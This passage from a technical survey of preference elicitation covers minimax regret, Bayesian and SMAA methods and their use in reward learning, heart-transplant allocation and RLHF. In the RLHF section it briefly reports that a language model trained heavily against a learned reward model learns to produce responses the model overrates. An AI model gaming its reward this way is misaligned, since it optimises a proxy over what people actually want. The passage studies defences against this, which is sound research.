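| 0.5 | 0.043 | 0.032–0.055 |

Allowing for some doubt about every answer more than halved the loss, and setting the confidence at 0.5 or 0.7 made little difference. The analyst therefore doesn't need to know the error rate precisely. The method sometimes found a contradiction by the third question, but the simulation then stopped and recommended the best option so far. Adam and Destercke leave repairing contradictions to later work.

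The simulated users were also as likely to make a mistake on an easy comparison as on a close one. If real people err mostly when two options are nearly equal, their mistakes will tend to do less harm, and the advantage over ordinary minimax regret may be smaller.

### How likely each answer is

A probability model of error can take closeness into account. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, use the logistic model, which also appears in the training of language models on human comparisons. The probability that a person picks P over R is

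1 / (1 + e^((U(R) − U(P))/τ))

where τ measures how erratic the person is. With τ = 1, the person in the example, for whom R is worth 1.9 more than P, picks P 13 per cent of the time. If R were worth only 0.1 more, they would pick P 48 per cent of the time.

Bayes' rule then multiplies the probability of each weighting by the chance that someone with that weighting would give the answer. The slip multiplies the probability of the true weights by 0.13 and that of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), which favours P, by 0.79. This makes the true weights six times less likely relative to this rival, but doesn't rule them out. If the two weightings were equally likely before the slip and the person then answered "R" to the same question twice, the true weights would be nearly three times as likely as the rival.

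This recovery relies on errors being independent given the weights. A person who has misunderstood what criterion 3 measures will make the same mistake every time, and further answers will only make the analyst more confident in the wrong weights.

Bayesian ordinal regression applies this kind of updating to the additive value functions of UTA. Ru and co-authors developed a version for choice and ranking in 2022. All such methods need a prior, which is the set of probabilities assigned before the first answer.

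### Shares of the compatible set

The usual starting point is to treat all value functions as equally likely. Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA) does this and reports how often each option takes each rank. In practice the analyst draws a large sample of compatible functions and counts. With only three weights, the exact shares follow from areas in the triangle. After "P is better than Q", they are:

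| Option | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 73% | 27% | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 22% | 74% | 4% |
| R | 27% | 17% | 5% | 52% |
| S | 0 | 34% | 22% | 44% |

These shares are called rank acceptability indices. The pairwise winning index is the share of functions that rank one option above another, and it is 56 per cent for Q over R. Kadziński and Tervonen combine these probabilities with the necessary and possible relations, so the person can see which conclusions are certain and the share of functions for which each of the others holds.

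The original version of SMAA measured only how often each option ranked first. *SMAA-2* extended this to all ranks, because an extreme option can rank first under many weightings but poorly under others. R, for example, ranks first under 27 per cent of the weightings but last under 52 per cent.

A uniform distribution over weights depends on how the analyst has scored the criteria. If criterion 1 is scored out of five instead of ten, equal probabilities for the new weights give P 57 per cent of first places and R 43 per cent, instead of 73 and 27, although the person has said nothing different. Treating all weightings as equally likely is therefore a substantive assumption about what people tend to want, and that assumption changes with the choice of units.

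First-place shares also depend on which options are listed. Suppose two criteria have unknown weights, again uniformly distributed. The option (0.7, 0) comes first under 54 per cent of the weightings and (0, 0.6) under 46 per cent. Adding (0.6, 0.225) changes the shares to 31 per cent for (0.7, 0), 38 per cent for (0, 0.6) and 31 per cent for the new option. The new option takes most of its share from (0.7, 0), which it resembles, so (0, 0.6) now leads. Elections have the same problem when two similar candidates split the vote.

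The pairwise winning index avoids this reversal, because (0.7, 0) still beats (0, 0.6) under 54 per cent of the weightings. Expected value also avoids it, because it is 0.35 for (0.7, 0) and 0.30 for (0, 0.6) regardless of which other options are available. Unlike a count of first places, expected value reflects how much better one option is than another. The added option has the highest expected value of the three, at 0.41.

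Probabilities can also come from the person's own statements. Arcidiacono and colleagues distinguish firm preferences from tendencies, such as "I have a certain tendency to prefer R to P". A firm preference removes the functions that contradict it, while a tendency only requires the functions that favour R to have more total probability than those that favour P. An earlier method, subjective stochastic ordinal regression, chooses the probabilities that maximise the smallest difference between these totals across all the stated preferences. If the person states only one tendency, this method puts all the probability on functions that favour R, so it treats a hesitant statement as certain. Averaging over many admissible sets of probabilities can reduce this effect.

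The earlier method can also give very different probabilities to almost identical value functions. Arcidiacono and colleagues prevent this by choosing a reference function and giving every other function a lower probability the farther it is from the reference. This gives smoother results, but the analyst must choose the reference function and how fast the probability falls with distance.

### What a question is worth on average

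With probabilities over the value functions, the analyst can rate a question by how much its answer should improve the choice. The expected value of information is

the average, over the possible answers, of the expected value of the best option after that answer − the expected value of the best option now

In the running example, suppose all weightings that fit "P is better than Q" are equally likely and the next answer will be correct. P is the best choice now, with an expected value of 6.63.

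| Question | Expected value of information |
|---|---|
| P or R? | 0.36 |
| Q or R? | 0.20 |
| R or S? | 0.20 |
| Q or S? | 0 |

"P or R?" is the best question, as it was under minimax regret. "Q or S?" would not help, even though its answer would remove at least 37 per cent of the weightings, because P would still have the highest expected value either way. Vendrov and colleagues raise this objection to strategies that choose questions by how much information they yield, since often only a small part of that information affects the recommendation.

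If answers can be wrong, asking "P or R?" a second time also has some value. With error-free answers it would have none.

The drawback is the amount of computation. A shop with a million products has about 500 billion pairs to consider, and rating a single pair means finding the best product after each possible answer. Vendrov and colleagues avoid searching through the pairs by using imaginary products whose attributes can vary continuously. They adjust these attributes step by step to raise the value of the question, then replace each imaginary product with the nearest real one. Query iteration never makes a question worse when answers are error-free, but under the logistic model it can lose a limited amount of value.

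### Learning from blank cards

*Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation*, from September 2026, applies Bayesian updating to answers that also express strength of preference. In each session the person ranks a few options and places blank cards between neighbours, with more cards for a bigger gap. Earlier deck-of-cards methods turned the ranking into hard constraints. The new method treats each gap as a noisy observation. If z is the true difference in value between neighbours a and b, the probability that the person ranks a higher and places e cards is

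σ(z − θₑ) − σ(z − θₑ₊₁), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

The thresholds θ specify how strong a preference must feel before the person adds another card. The method estimates them along with the value function, since one person may use cards more freely than another. Every possible answer has nonzero probability, so no answer can leave the set of compatible value functions empty. The probabilities after one session become the prior for the next.

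There are two versions. One samples value functions from the updated probabilities, and the other computes a single best-fitting function. Both have a guarantee about predicting answers. A method's loss on an answer is minus the logarithm of the probability it had given to that answer. After n gaps, its total loss exceeds that of the best fixed model chosen with hindsight by at most a constant plus a multiple of log n. (For the single-function version, this also requires the answers to keep adding information about every parameter.)

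The guarantee holds even if the person answers carelessly, but it is relative to the best fixed model. If someone answers at random, no fixed model predicts them well, so matching the best one is of little use. The paper calls the excess loss "regret", but it measures failed predictions and does not limit the value lost by choosing the wrong option.

The evidence about rankings comes from simulations covering 768 combinations of problem size, number of sessions and error rate. The true value functions were curves that the fitted model could only approximate. The table shows the averages after one session.

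| Method | Pairs in the right order | True best option ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| New method, single function | 79% | 40% |
| New method, sampled functions | 75% | 33% |
| Hard constraints, single function | 75% | 25% |
| Hard constraints, uniform sample (SMAA) | 72% | 27% |

The comparison covers only one session because the older methods have no rule for handling a later session that contradicts an earlier one. With only three criteria, the uniform sample ordered pairs about as well as the Bayesian sample, so the error model helps mainly in larger problems. Across all sessions, the single-function version ordered 87 per cent of pairs correctly when the answers were error-free and 82 per cent at the highest error rate, where about a fifth of the comparisons in the data were reversed.

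An illustrative application ranks the health systems of 21 Italian regions on prevention, primary care and hospital care. With linear marginal values, Veneto ranks first in 68 per cent of the sampled functions after one session and in 88 per cent after three. The weight on prevention remains uncertain, with a 90 per cent range from 0.11 to 0.88, but Veneto ranks first under most weightings in that range.

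Much of this support comes from the prior. In the straight-line version, the prior amounts to a uniform distribution over the weights, which gives Veneto a probability of about 66 per cent of ranking first before the person has said anything. The first session therefore added about two percentage points, and all three sessions together added about 23.

### Sets or priors

The choice between the two approaches depends on which assumptions an analyst can defend. Minimax regret needs no probabilities, but its limit on the person's loss holds only if all their answers are correct and their value function belongs to the assumed family.

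Choosing the option with the highest expected value gives the smallest average loss, but only if the prior and the error model are both right. According to Vendrov and colleagues, the prior for a recommender system typically comes from past interactions with other users, so a large shop may be able to estimate it well. A one-off public decision usually has no such record, and Salo and Hämäläinen expect eliciting the probabilities from people would take a major effort.

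Using a good prior also protects average customers better than unusual ones. Suppose few customers have weights like (0.1, 0, 0.9). A shop that maximises expected value will recommend P to them until it learns otherwise from their answers, and P is worth 3 less to each of them than R. Minimax regret counts that loss in full, however rare such customers are, which is also why critics call it too cautious.

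Adam and Destercke object that Bayesian methods hide contradictions, because they rescale the probabilities to add to 1 after every answer. The final probabilities do hide contradictions, but the analyst can look at how probable the answers were before the rescaling. The deck-of-cards method already computes this as its prediction loss. If that loss keeps growing quickly, either the person is inconsistent or the model is wrong.

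A harder problem for both sides is that tolerating wrong answers conflicts with giving a worst-case guarantee. If any answer might be wrong, no answer can rule out a value function completely, so the largest possible loss stays at its initial value, which is 4 in the running example. To reduce it, the analyst must assume that some answers are certain or that at most a fixed number are wrong. Possibility theory reduces the conflict by averaging over nested sets, but the average no longer bounds the true loss when an answer is wrong.

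Priors are most tempting for the wide families of functions that Spliet and Tervonen doubted, because a prior produces a complete ranking from the same few statements. The ranking of pairs that the statements don't settle then depends on the prior, as Veneto's did at first. If the set represents incomplete values, the probabilities also need a different interpretation. There is then no hidden preference to discover, so P's 73 per cent can't be the chance that the person secretly prefers P.

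An analyst who accepts a uniform prior for the sake of argument can still report the worst-case loss alongside the probabilistic results. After the answer "P is better than Q", choosing P could lose up to 4, but it loses something for only 27 per cent of the weightings, and the average loss is 0.36. Someone buying a kettle may be content with the average. Someone who would find a loss of 4 unacceptable should answer "P or R?" first. Because that one reply decides the recommendation, the analyst should check it with a differently worded question, such as "X or Y?", before telling them that the regret is zero.

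## Learning a set of reward functions in AI systems

In 2013, developers of robust ordinal regression presented the method to machine-learning researchers, who also work on learning rankings from examples. The developers argued that the two fields share this problem but have different aims. Machine-learning researchers usually look for the one model that best predicts preferences. Robust ordinal regression, on the constructive view, helps a particular person form preferences, so the person learns along with the model.

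A decision analyst typically has a few dozen options and a handful of statements from one person, while a search engine has millions of documents and the clicks of many users. The search engine's designers want to predict what new users will like, and they treat contradictions in the data as noise, whereas the analyst shows them to the person. The analyst also knows whether higher or lower values are better on each criterion, which a machine-learning model usually has to learn from the data.

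The developers chose not to compare the two approaches experimentally, because they saw no objective truth to test against and no way to measure how much a person had learned. This is a good reason not to rank the methods by how well they recover true weights, but researchers could still run a more modest test of whether the functions that fit a person's first answers also predict their later ones.

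### From options to behaviour

Most of the terms of decision analysis have a direct counterpart in systems that learn a reward function from people.

| Decision analysis | Reward learning |
|---|---|
| Option | A behaviour, such as a robot's route or a chatbot's response |
| Criterion | A feature of the behaviour, such as the time it takes |
| Value function | Reward function |
| "P is better than Q" | A comparison that removes every reward function ranking Q at least as high |
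| Compatible set | All the reward functions that remain |
| Necessary preference | Every remaining reward function ranks one behaviour at least as high as the other |
| Maximum regret | The most reward a behaviour could lose to the best available one |

The translation is exact when the reward at each step is a weighted sum of known features. A route's total reward is then the same weighted sum of its feature totals. If a delivery robot has four routes with the totals (9, 2, 5), (5, 7, 5), (3, 5, 9) and (6, 5, 4), comparing them is the same as comparing P, Q, R and S. Once someone judges P better than Q, every reward function compatible with that judgement also ranks P above S.

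A robot that makes many deliveries can also mix its routes. Given the preference "P is better than Q", the minimax regret of a single route is 4. Suppose the robot takes P with probability p and R otherwise. If only criterion 1 matters, it loses 6(1 − p) on average compared with always taking P. If only criterion 3 matters, it loses 4p on average compared with always taking R. The two losses are equal at p = 0.6, which reduces the maximum regret to 2.4. This limit applies only to the average loss, and a single delivery can still lose 4 or 6.

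Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier began applying minimax regret to planning with partly known rewards in 2009. The options in such problems are policies, or rules for choosing an action in every situation. Even 50 situations with two actions each allow about 10¹⁵ policies, too many to compare one by one.

Inverse reinforcement learning builds the set from behaviour instead of answers. If a person takes P when all four routes are open, and the observer assumes they chose the best route, this implies three comparisons. The weightings that fit all three fill about a third of the original triangle. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) notes that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Without further restrictions, even a reward of zero everywhere fits, since it makes all behaviour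 equally good. UTA's scaling and its margin for strict preferences rule out the zero reward.

Most methods in the field then pick one reward function from this feasible set, for example by matching the feature totals of the observed behaviour or by maximising entropy, a measure of randomness. These rules have the same weakness as the ones Beuthe and Scannella tried on road projects. Robotics researchers later used maximum regret to choose which two trajectories a person should compare, an approach that uses the disagreement within the set.

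### Asking people what a transplant system should achieve

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* covers the whole process of turning people's answers into a working policy for allocating donor hearts. The current US policy sorts patients into 68 tiers by medical urgency, blood match and distance from the donor. For newer allocation rules, officials have asked people which patient attributes, such as blood type or distance, should count for more. The paper argues that this confuses means with ends. Its method asks people which results they want from the whole system, and a computer then finds the rule that best achieves them.

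Each question shows two sets of results, and the participant picks one or answers "too close to call". In one example, the second set has 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list and more years of life gained per heart, but 95 fewer transplants a year, including 55 fewer for people from disadvantaged communities. The results are hypothetical, so existing policies may not be able to produce them.

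The interview has two phases. Up to 30 questions each cut the compatible set through its analytic centre, as in the polyhedral method from market research. This usually works quickly, but nobody has proved an upper bound on how many questions it needs.

The second phase has such a limit and relies on a geometrical fact. Suppose every set of results is scaled so that the squares of its scores add to 1. The set that a person likes best then points in the same direction as their weights. For example, someone with weights proportional to (0.6, 0.8) values the results (0.6, 0.8) at 1, (0.8, 0.6) at 0.96 and (1, 0) at 0.6. Finding the favourite therefore reveals the weights:

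1. The program covers the range of possible results with millions of candidates.
2. It draws a small random sample and asks the person to sort it, two candidates at a time.
3. It removes every candidate that cannot beat the current favourite under any weights compatible with the answers.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until few candidates are left, then asks the person to compare those.

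The third step uses a linear programme to test for necessary preference, which eliminates most of the candidates without showing them to the person.

If a person has linear utility and makes no mistakes, the estimated weights end up within a chosen distance ε of the true weights, with both scaled to length 1. With d outcomes, the expected number of questions grows roughly as d² log²(1/ε), apart from a smaller logarithmic factor. No method based on comparisons can guarantee this accuracy with fewer than about d log(1/ε) questions. The assumption of linear utility matters because, if utilities could be any functions that never fall as results improve, finding the outcome with the highest total utility for even two people could require exponentially many questions.

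In simulations with six outcomes, the two-phase method needed fewer questions than either phase alone or a method based on minimax regret. Another method, which searches one attribute at a time, needed about as many questions, but the two-phase method's error was 30 per cent lower when the answers were noisy.

### Why low regret may not carry over

Ending the interview when regret is low would make it much shorter, but low regret is guaranteed only for the options considered, as the earlier example of a fifth option showed. The set of achievable transplant policies changes with medical practice and donor supply, so the heart-transplant study estimates the weights themselves.

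Regret can serve this purpose if the analyst computes it over every possible set of results of length 1. If û is the estimated direction of the weights and u ranges over the compatible directions, the maximum regret is then

½ × the largest value of ‖û − u‖²

where ‖û − u‖ is the distance between them. An accuracy of 0.05 therefore requires a regret of 0.00125.

### What the participants' answers produced

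Twenty-six people completed the heart-transplant interview, answering between 17 and 74 questions each, with an average of 40. The study excluded another 22 who gave up after about eight questions. The participants came from academic communities, and more than half had doctorates, so their weights may differ from those of patients or the public.

Ten further questions tested each person's estimated utility function, a modest check that the 2013 comparison did not include. The functions matched 76 per cent of the answers, or 80 per cent without the "too close to call" replies. The 80 per cent rises to 94 per cent if predictions also count as correct when the estimated values favour the rejected option by at most 0.1. For a consistent person with linear utility, the guarantee rules out larger disagreements on results like those in the interview. The remaining 6 per cent probably reflect mistakes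 or values that no weighted sum can represent.

The study also tested whether language models given people's explanations of their choices could predict their answers better than the linear functions. For the 13 participants who gave explanations, the linear functions predicted 82.3 per cent of the answers and the best language-model method predicted 79.2 per cent. The difference is four answers out of 130, and two of the three language models were small. This supports the linear functions as practical predictors but is weak evidence that people's values are linear.

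The researchers averaged the 26 sets of weights and trained an allocation policy to maximise the resulting utility. They trained it on records from January to March 2019 and simulated the rest of that year. The table compares the new policy with the current policy and with one that always picks the patient expected to gain the most years of life.

| Outcome | Average weight | Present policy | Most life years | New policy |
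|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Miles travelled per heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 |
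| Share of the best possible utility | | 66% | 92% | 95% |

The best possible utility is what a planner could achieve by knowing in advance which hearts and patients would arrive. The new policy improves on the present one in every respect except distance. However, the simple policy, which uses none of the participants' answers, achieves about 90% of the improvement in utility. Using the answers mainly helps people from disadvantaged communities and patients who are hard to match.

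During the interview, the method keeps a set of compatible weights, with a small allowance for errors. It then reduces each person's set to a single weight vector, and the optimiser receives only the average of these vectors. The set helps to choose questions and estimate weights, but the optimiser does not use it to choose a policy. The average also hides a lot of disagreement. The weight on hard-to-match patients has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.16, which suggests that a few participants cared about these patients far more than the rest.

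### Regret around a learned reward model

Chatbot developers usually work with far more data and no list of criteria. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a neural network, called a reward model, to predict which of two responses people prefer, often with the logistic model of error. They then train the language model to produce responses with high predicted rewards.

The reward model is only an estimate, and a language model optimized heavily against it will learn to produce responses that it scores too highly. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which the predicted reward kept rising during training, while a stronger reward model, used in place of human judgement, rated the responses higher at first and then lower.

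To address this, they minimise the maximum regret over a set of rewards around the learned one. The set contains every distribution of reward functions within a Wasserstein distance δ of the reward model. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. Only the average reward of each response affects the result, so the set reduces to the condition that, for each prompt, the absolute errors in the responses' rewards sum to at most δ.

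Let r̂ᵢ be the learned reward of response i and πᵢ the probability of producing it. The maximum regret is

δ + the largest value of (r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ) − the sum of all πᵢr̂ᵢ

In the worst case, the whole error falls on one response that already has a high reward but that the language model rarely produces. The language model should therefore give some probability to close competitors of the top response.

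For example, suppose P, Q, R and S are responses and the reward model has learned the weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). If δ is 1, always producing P has a maximum regret of 0.5, because Q's true reward could be 6.6 instead of 5.6. Producing P 75 per cent of the time and Q 25 per cent reduces this to 0.375, the lowest possible value. A larger δ spreads the probability further.

| Response | Learned reward | Probability if δ = 1 | Probability if δ = 4 |
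|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6.1 | 75% | 41% |
| Q | 5.6 | 25% | 29% |
| S | 5.3 | 0 | 21% |
| R | 4.8 | 0 | 9% |

With δ at 1, maximising the worst-case reward over the same set would give P and Q 50 per cent each. Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks all the responses correctly, the regret rule achieves at least as much true reward as the worst-case rule, even if the sizes of the learned rewards are wrong.

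This set is very different from a compatible set. Once a person has said that P is better than Q, Q cannot be the best response, and no weighting puts S first. Only R could still beat P, yet the regret rule gives R the least probability. The set includes rewards that contradict the person's answer, because each response's error can vary separately. It also excludes rewards that agree with the answer but are far from the learned ones. For example, putting all the weight on criterion 3 gives rewards that differ from the learned ones by 7.2 in total, well above either value of δ.

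A developer could reply that a neural reward model has no known criteria that would show which errors occur together, and that some of the answers it was trained on are wrong anyway. A set that treats errors as independent is then a reasonable way to represent what the developer doesn't know. But the developer's choice of δ determines the size of that set, not what people have said.

### From the formula to training

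A language model has too many possible responses to list, so Wang and colleagues work with small samples, which often miss the response that causes the worst case. They therefore replace the largest value in the formula with a smooth average that favours high values, which they can estimate from the sample. In training, this amounts to adding a bonus to the learned reward of each sampled response. They also increase δ as the language model moves away from its starting point, because the reward model is then less reliable.

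The experiments tested the method on a language model with half a billion parameters. A separate reward model, not used in the training updates, scored the results. The table shows each method's largest improvement, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Largest improvement |
|---|---|
| Regret, with smoothing and a growing δ | 1.43 |
| GRPO, standard training on groups of sampled responses | 1.27 |
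| PPO, an older standard method | 1.20 |
| Regret, using the largest value in each sample | 1.17 |
| Several reward models, with a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 |
| Several reward models, averaged | 0.94 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 |

The comparison supports using regret rather than worst-case reward, since both methods had the same information about the size of the set. The regret rule using the largest sampled value didn't beat standard training, so the gain also depends on how the rule is approximated. These approximations make the method practical, but the trained model's regret no longer has a calculated limit. The judge was another reward model rather than a person, and the researchers used a stronger reward model to tune settings such as the growth of δ.

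### One derivation for several kinds of caution

The methods in the table that use several reward models belong to a larger group, in which developers train an ensemble, usually of three to ten reward models, and combine their scores. They may average the scores, take the lowest, or subtract a penalty that grows with disagreement between the models. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three rules from one formula.

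They treat the reward r of a response as uncertain, with a probability distribution p. An imaginary opponent may replace p with a worse distribution but pays a cost for moving away from it. The cost is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. When the opponent does as much harm as is worthwhile, the response's reward is

−β log E[e^(−r/β)]

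where E is the average under p. If β is very large, changing the distribution costs too much, and the formula gives the average reward. As β approaches zero, it gives the lowest reward that any model in the ensemble assigns. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula is exactly μ − σ²/(2β), which is the rule that penalises disagreement.

Suppose eight of ten models score a response at 6 and the other two, which have noticed a problem, score it at 2.

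| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Average | 5.2 |
| Exact formula, β = 1 | 3.5 |
| Exact formula, β = 0.25 | 2.4 |
| Lowest score | 2 |
| Disagreement penalty, β = 0.25 | −0.5 |

The last score is lower than any score the ten models gave, because the penalty assumes a normal distribution and these scores form two separate groups. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the penalty as the default for small ensembles, since it is hard to estimate the shape of the distribution from a few models. With five models, even the estimate of the variance has a typical error of about 71 per cent.

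Uncertainty about rewards does not by itself justify caution. A Bayesian derivation in the same work produces the formula with plus signs in place of both minus signs, so uncertainty raises a response's score. At β = 1, the response in the example would score 5.8. The developer has to decide separately whether to guard against errors, just as an analyst has to choose between maximin and maximax.

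All these rules score each response separately before comparing responses, which loses information that a compatible set keeps. This is also why maximin tied P with Q even after the person had said that P is better.

The rules also depend on the overall level of each model's scores, which comparisons cannot determine. Lowering all of one model's scores for a prompt by 10 points leaves its predictions about preferences unchanged. But that model would then probably give the lowest score to every response, so the result of the lowest-score rule would depend only on that model. Developers therefore have to put the models' scores on a common scale before applying the rules.

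### Learning several utilities from choices

The methods so far assume that one reward function is correct, even if nobody knows which. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2023), in *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes*, let a person keep several options instead of naming a favourite. Someone choosing among laptops might keep a fast one and a light one and reject the rest. Rejecting a laptop means at least one of those they kept is better, but they don't have to say which.

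The model explains these choices with several hidden utility functions. A person rejects an option if another option beats it on all the utilities, and keeps it otherwise. In an example with two utilities, three options have the values (1, 0), (0.54, −0.84) and (0, 1). The person rejects the second because the first beats it on both utilities, and keeps the first and third because no option beats either of them on both.

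The hidden utilities can be almost any smooth functions of an option's features. Each has a Gaussian process prior, a probability distribution that favors functions giving similar options similar values. An error model allows for mistakes. The method estimates the number of utilities by comparing how well models with different numbers of utilities predict choices left out of the fit.

The model can therefore use the reply "I cannot choose between P and R" as data about the whole set of utilities. No constraint on a single function can express this reply. If a person keeps P and R and rejects Q and S, a single utility can explain the choice only if the person considers P and R exactly equal. Otherwise, the explanation needs at least two utilities, such as those with weights (1, 0, 0) and (0.1, 0, 0.9).

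Benavoli and colleagues recognise that a person may be unable to compare options because they care about several things at once or because they do not know enough, such as whether they will use a laptop for simulations or office work. Their model represents both cases in the same way, so an AI system cannot tell from it whether more information would settle the choice.

The rule for keeping options is also less strict than potential optimality. If the three criteria were the utilities, a person would keep S even though no weighting makes S the best option.

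### Learning vectors of rewards and values

Other researchers learn a vector of rewards, with one number for each objective, and then ask how people weigh them. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (Cherukuri and Lala, 2025) represents the acceptable weightings as a cone, which is a set of directions. Cherukuri and Lala state that about d/ε² noisy comparisons are enough to learn the directions for d objectives to within an error of ε, ignoring a factor for the required confidence. Halving the error therefore requires four times as many comparisons.

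It's less clear that this recovers the whole cone. Their definition of success requires every estimated direction to lie close to a true one, but the estimates don't have to cover all the true directions, so a single correct weighting would be enough. Their basic model of feedback also allows someone to prefer one behaviour to another if any weighting in the cone favours it. This is possible preference, under which both "P over R" and "R over P" can be true. They avoid the conflict by assuming that one weighting determines the answers, so the cone represents the observer's ignorance of that weighting, not several values the person holds at once.

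The objectives themselves may also have to be learned. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues start with the names of values that matter in a situation. They use demonstrations and comparisons to learn a reward function for each value, which specifies how well any behaviour serves it, and the weights that an agent gives to the values. In the running example, this would mean learning P's score of 9 on criterion 1 as well as the weight on that criterion.

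The method was tested on simulated firefighters and on route choices in a road network based on Shanghai's. In the road network, several values tend to rise and fall together, which makes their weights harder to learn. If the fastest route is also always the cheapest, choosing it doesn't reveal whether the person cares about speed or cost. A set of compatible reward functions would include both possibilities, but this method, like most in the field, learns only one weighting of the values for each agent.

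### Too many parameters for exact answers

Linear programmes can test whether a preference is necessary because the unknown weights enter each comparison linearly. In a neural reward model, changing one parameter can alter the effect of many others. The parameter settings that fit a comparison may therefore form a curved region or several separate ones, and no known method can reliably perform an exact search of such regions when there are billions of parameters.

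A developer can restore linearity by adjusting only the network's last layer, which computes a weighted sum of internal features. Hahami and colleagues recommend a probabilistic version of this approach, which gives a simple formula for the uncertainty about a response's reward. But as the running example shows, an exact compatible set for the last layer would probably support very few firm conclusions.

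The trade used to explain why P is better than S turned P into (6.6, 5, 5), which exceeds S by (0.6, 0, 1). This remainder favours P only because no weight can be negative. If the third criterion could have a negative weight, the remainder could count against P, and the ranking of P and S would remain undetermined. Nobody knows in advance whether a network's internal features are good or bad, so their weights can have either sign.

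A new comparison then follows only if the difference between its two options' scores is a sum of non-negative multiples of the differences in the comparisons already made. Suppose the last layer has 1,000 features and people have made 500 comparisons. Their differences span at most 500 of the 1,000 dimensions, and almost every new pair of responses will also differ in a direction outside that span, so the existing comparisons don't settle it. More comparisons would settle more pairs, but large collections of human judgements nearly always contain contradictions, which leave the compatible set empty unless the method allows for error.

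### When a few models agree

An ensemble avoids this calculation by sampling a few reward functions, but agreement among them is weaker evidence than necessary preference. Given the judgement "P is better than Q", 11/15 of the compatible weightings rank P above R. If a developer drew five of them independently and at random, all five would rank P above R about 21 per cent of the time. The developer might then treat that order as certain, even though more than a quarter of the compatible weightings disagree.

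Rare disagreements are much harder to find. If 1 per cent of the compatible functions would reverse a ranking, a developer would need 299 independent draws for a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one of them. Ensembles have far fewer members, and those members usually share training data and a starting network. Hahami and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensemble members can make the same errors, and that taking the lowest score can do worse than averaging the scores if the ensemble is small or its members are too alike.

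Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. If two models fit all the comparisons but rank a new pair in opposite orders, then the comparisons don't determine the order of that pair, at least within the family of functions the developer has chosen.

### Options that nobody has listed

Computing maximum regret also requires finding the best alternative to whatever the system might do. Boutilier and colleagues could find it among 62 billion car configurations because each configuration was a combination of known parts with separate values. A program that writes text cannot search every possible response in a comparable way. It can compare a response with the alternatives it has sampled, but this gives only a lower bound on maximum regret. If a much better response turns up once in a million samples, a group of 16 samples will include it about once in 60,000 attempts.

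Optimisation adds another problem because the options change as the system learns. A reward model may be accurate for the responses that people compared but wrong about the unusual ones that training later produces. An analyst with a fixed list of options can ask about the two that matter most, while a developer has to keep collecting comparisons as new kinds of response appear, or limit how far the language model may move from its earlier responses.

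### Answers from many people

A compatible set describes one person's preferences, but a chatbot's training data usually mix the answers of thousands of people. If one person prefers P to R and another prefers R to P, no single reward function fits both, even if neither has made a mistake.

The logistic model fits such answers by treating disagreement as a weak preference. Suppose six people in ten care only about criterion 1 and the other four only about criterion 3. The majority prefer P to R by 6 points, and the rest prefer R by 4, so P wins 60 per cent of the pooled comparisons. With τ = 1, the reward model fits this result by giving P an advantage of only 0.4, as it would if all ten people were almost indifferent. Wang and colleagues define the true reward as an average over users, so guarding against errors in that average doesn't protect the minority either.

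Keeping a separate compatible set for each person would preserve these differences, but it could take many questions, as in the heart-transplant study, which asked each participant 40. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise in which everyone shares one vector of rewards, which defines what each value means, while groups of similar people have their own weights. People compare behaviours overall and on each value separately, so the method can distinguish disagreement about what is safe from disagreement about how much safety matters.

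The method looks for groups that represent their members well but differ clearly from one another. It measures the difference between two groups by the share of pairs they rank in opposite orders. In the running example, groups with weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) disagree on four of the six pairs, so merging them would misrepresent many people.

This approach assumes that people nearly agree on what the values mean, which is more plausible for travel time than for fairness. The resulting collection has one weighting for each group because the groups differ, but it leaves out the other weightings that would fit each group's answers equally well, so it isn't a compatible set. A system would need a separate compatible set for every group to represent both the disagreement between groups and the uncertainty about each group's weights.

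## When an AI system should act, ask or hold back

A system that has learned a set of reward functions must still decide what to do when those functions rank the options differently. One simple policy is to act when one option is best under every function in the set, ask when an answer could change the choice, and otherwise hold back.

### A procedure with a tolerance and a price

The designers choose two numbers, both in units of value. The tolerance r is the largest loss they will accept, and c is the cost of asking one question. The system then works through three steps:

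1. Find the option with the smallest maximum regret, using necessary preference to break ties. If its regret is at most r, take it. A necessarily best option has no regret, so it always passes.
2. Otherwise, find the question whose least helpful answer would leave the smallest minimax regret. If even that answer would lower the regret by more than c, ask the question, add the answer to the constraints and return to step 1.
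3. If no question is worth its cost, or the person can't answer, hold back. Hand the open options to the person, or do something that keeps them all available.

Suppose r is 0.5, c is 0.2, and the person has said P is better than Q. Minimax regret is 4. The system asks "P or R?" because choosing either one would reduce the regret to zero. If the person says they can't choose, the regret stays at 4.

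If the person's values really don't rank P and R, more questions may never bring the regret down to r, so the procedure needs its third step.

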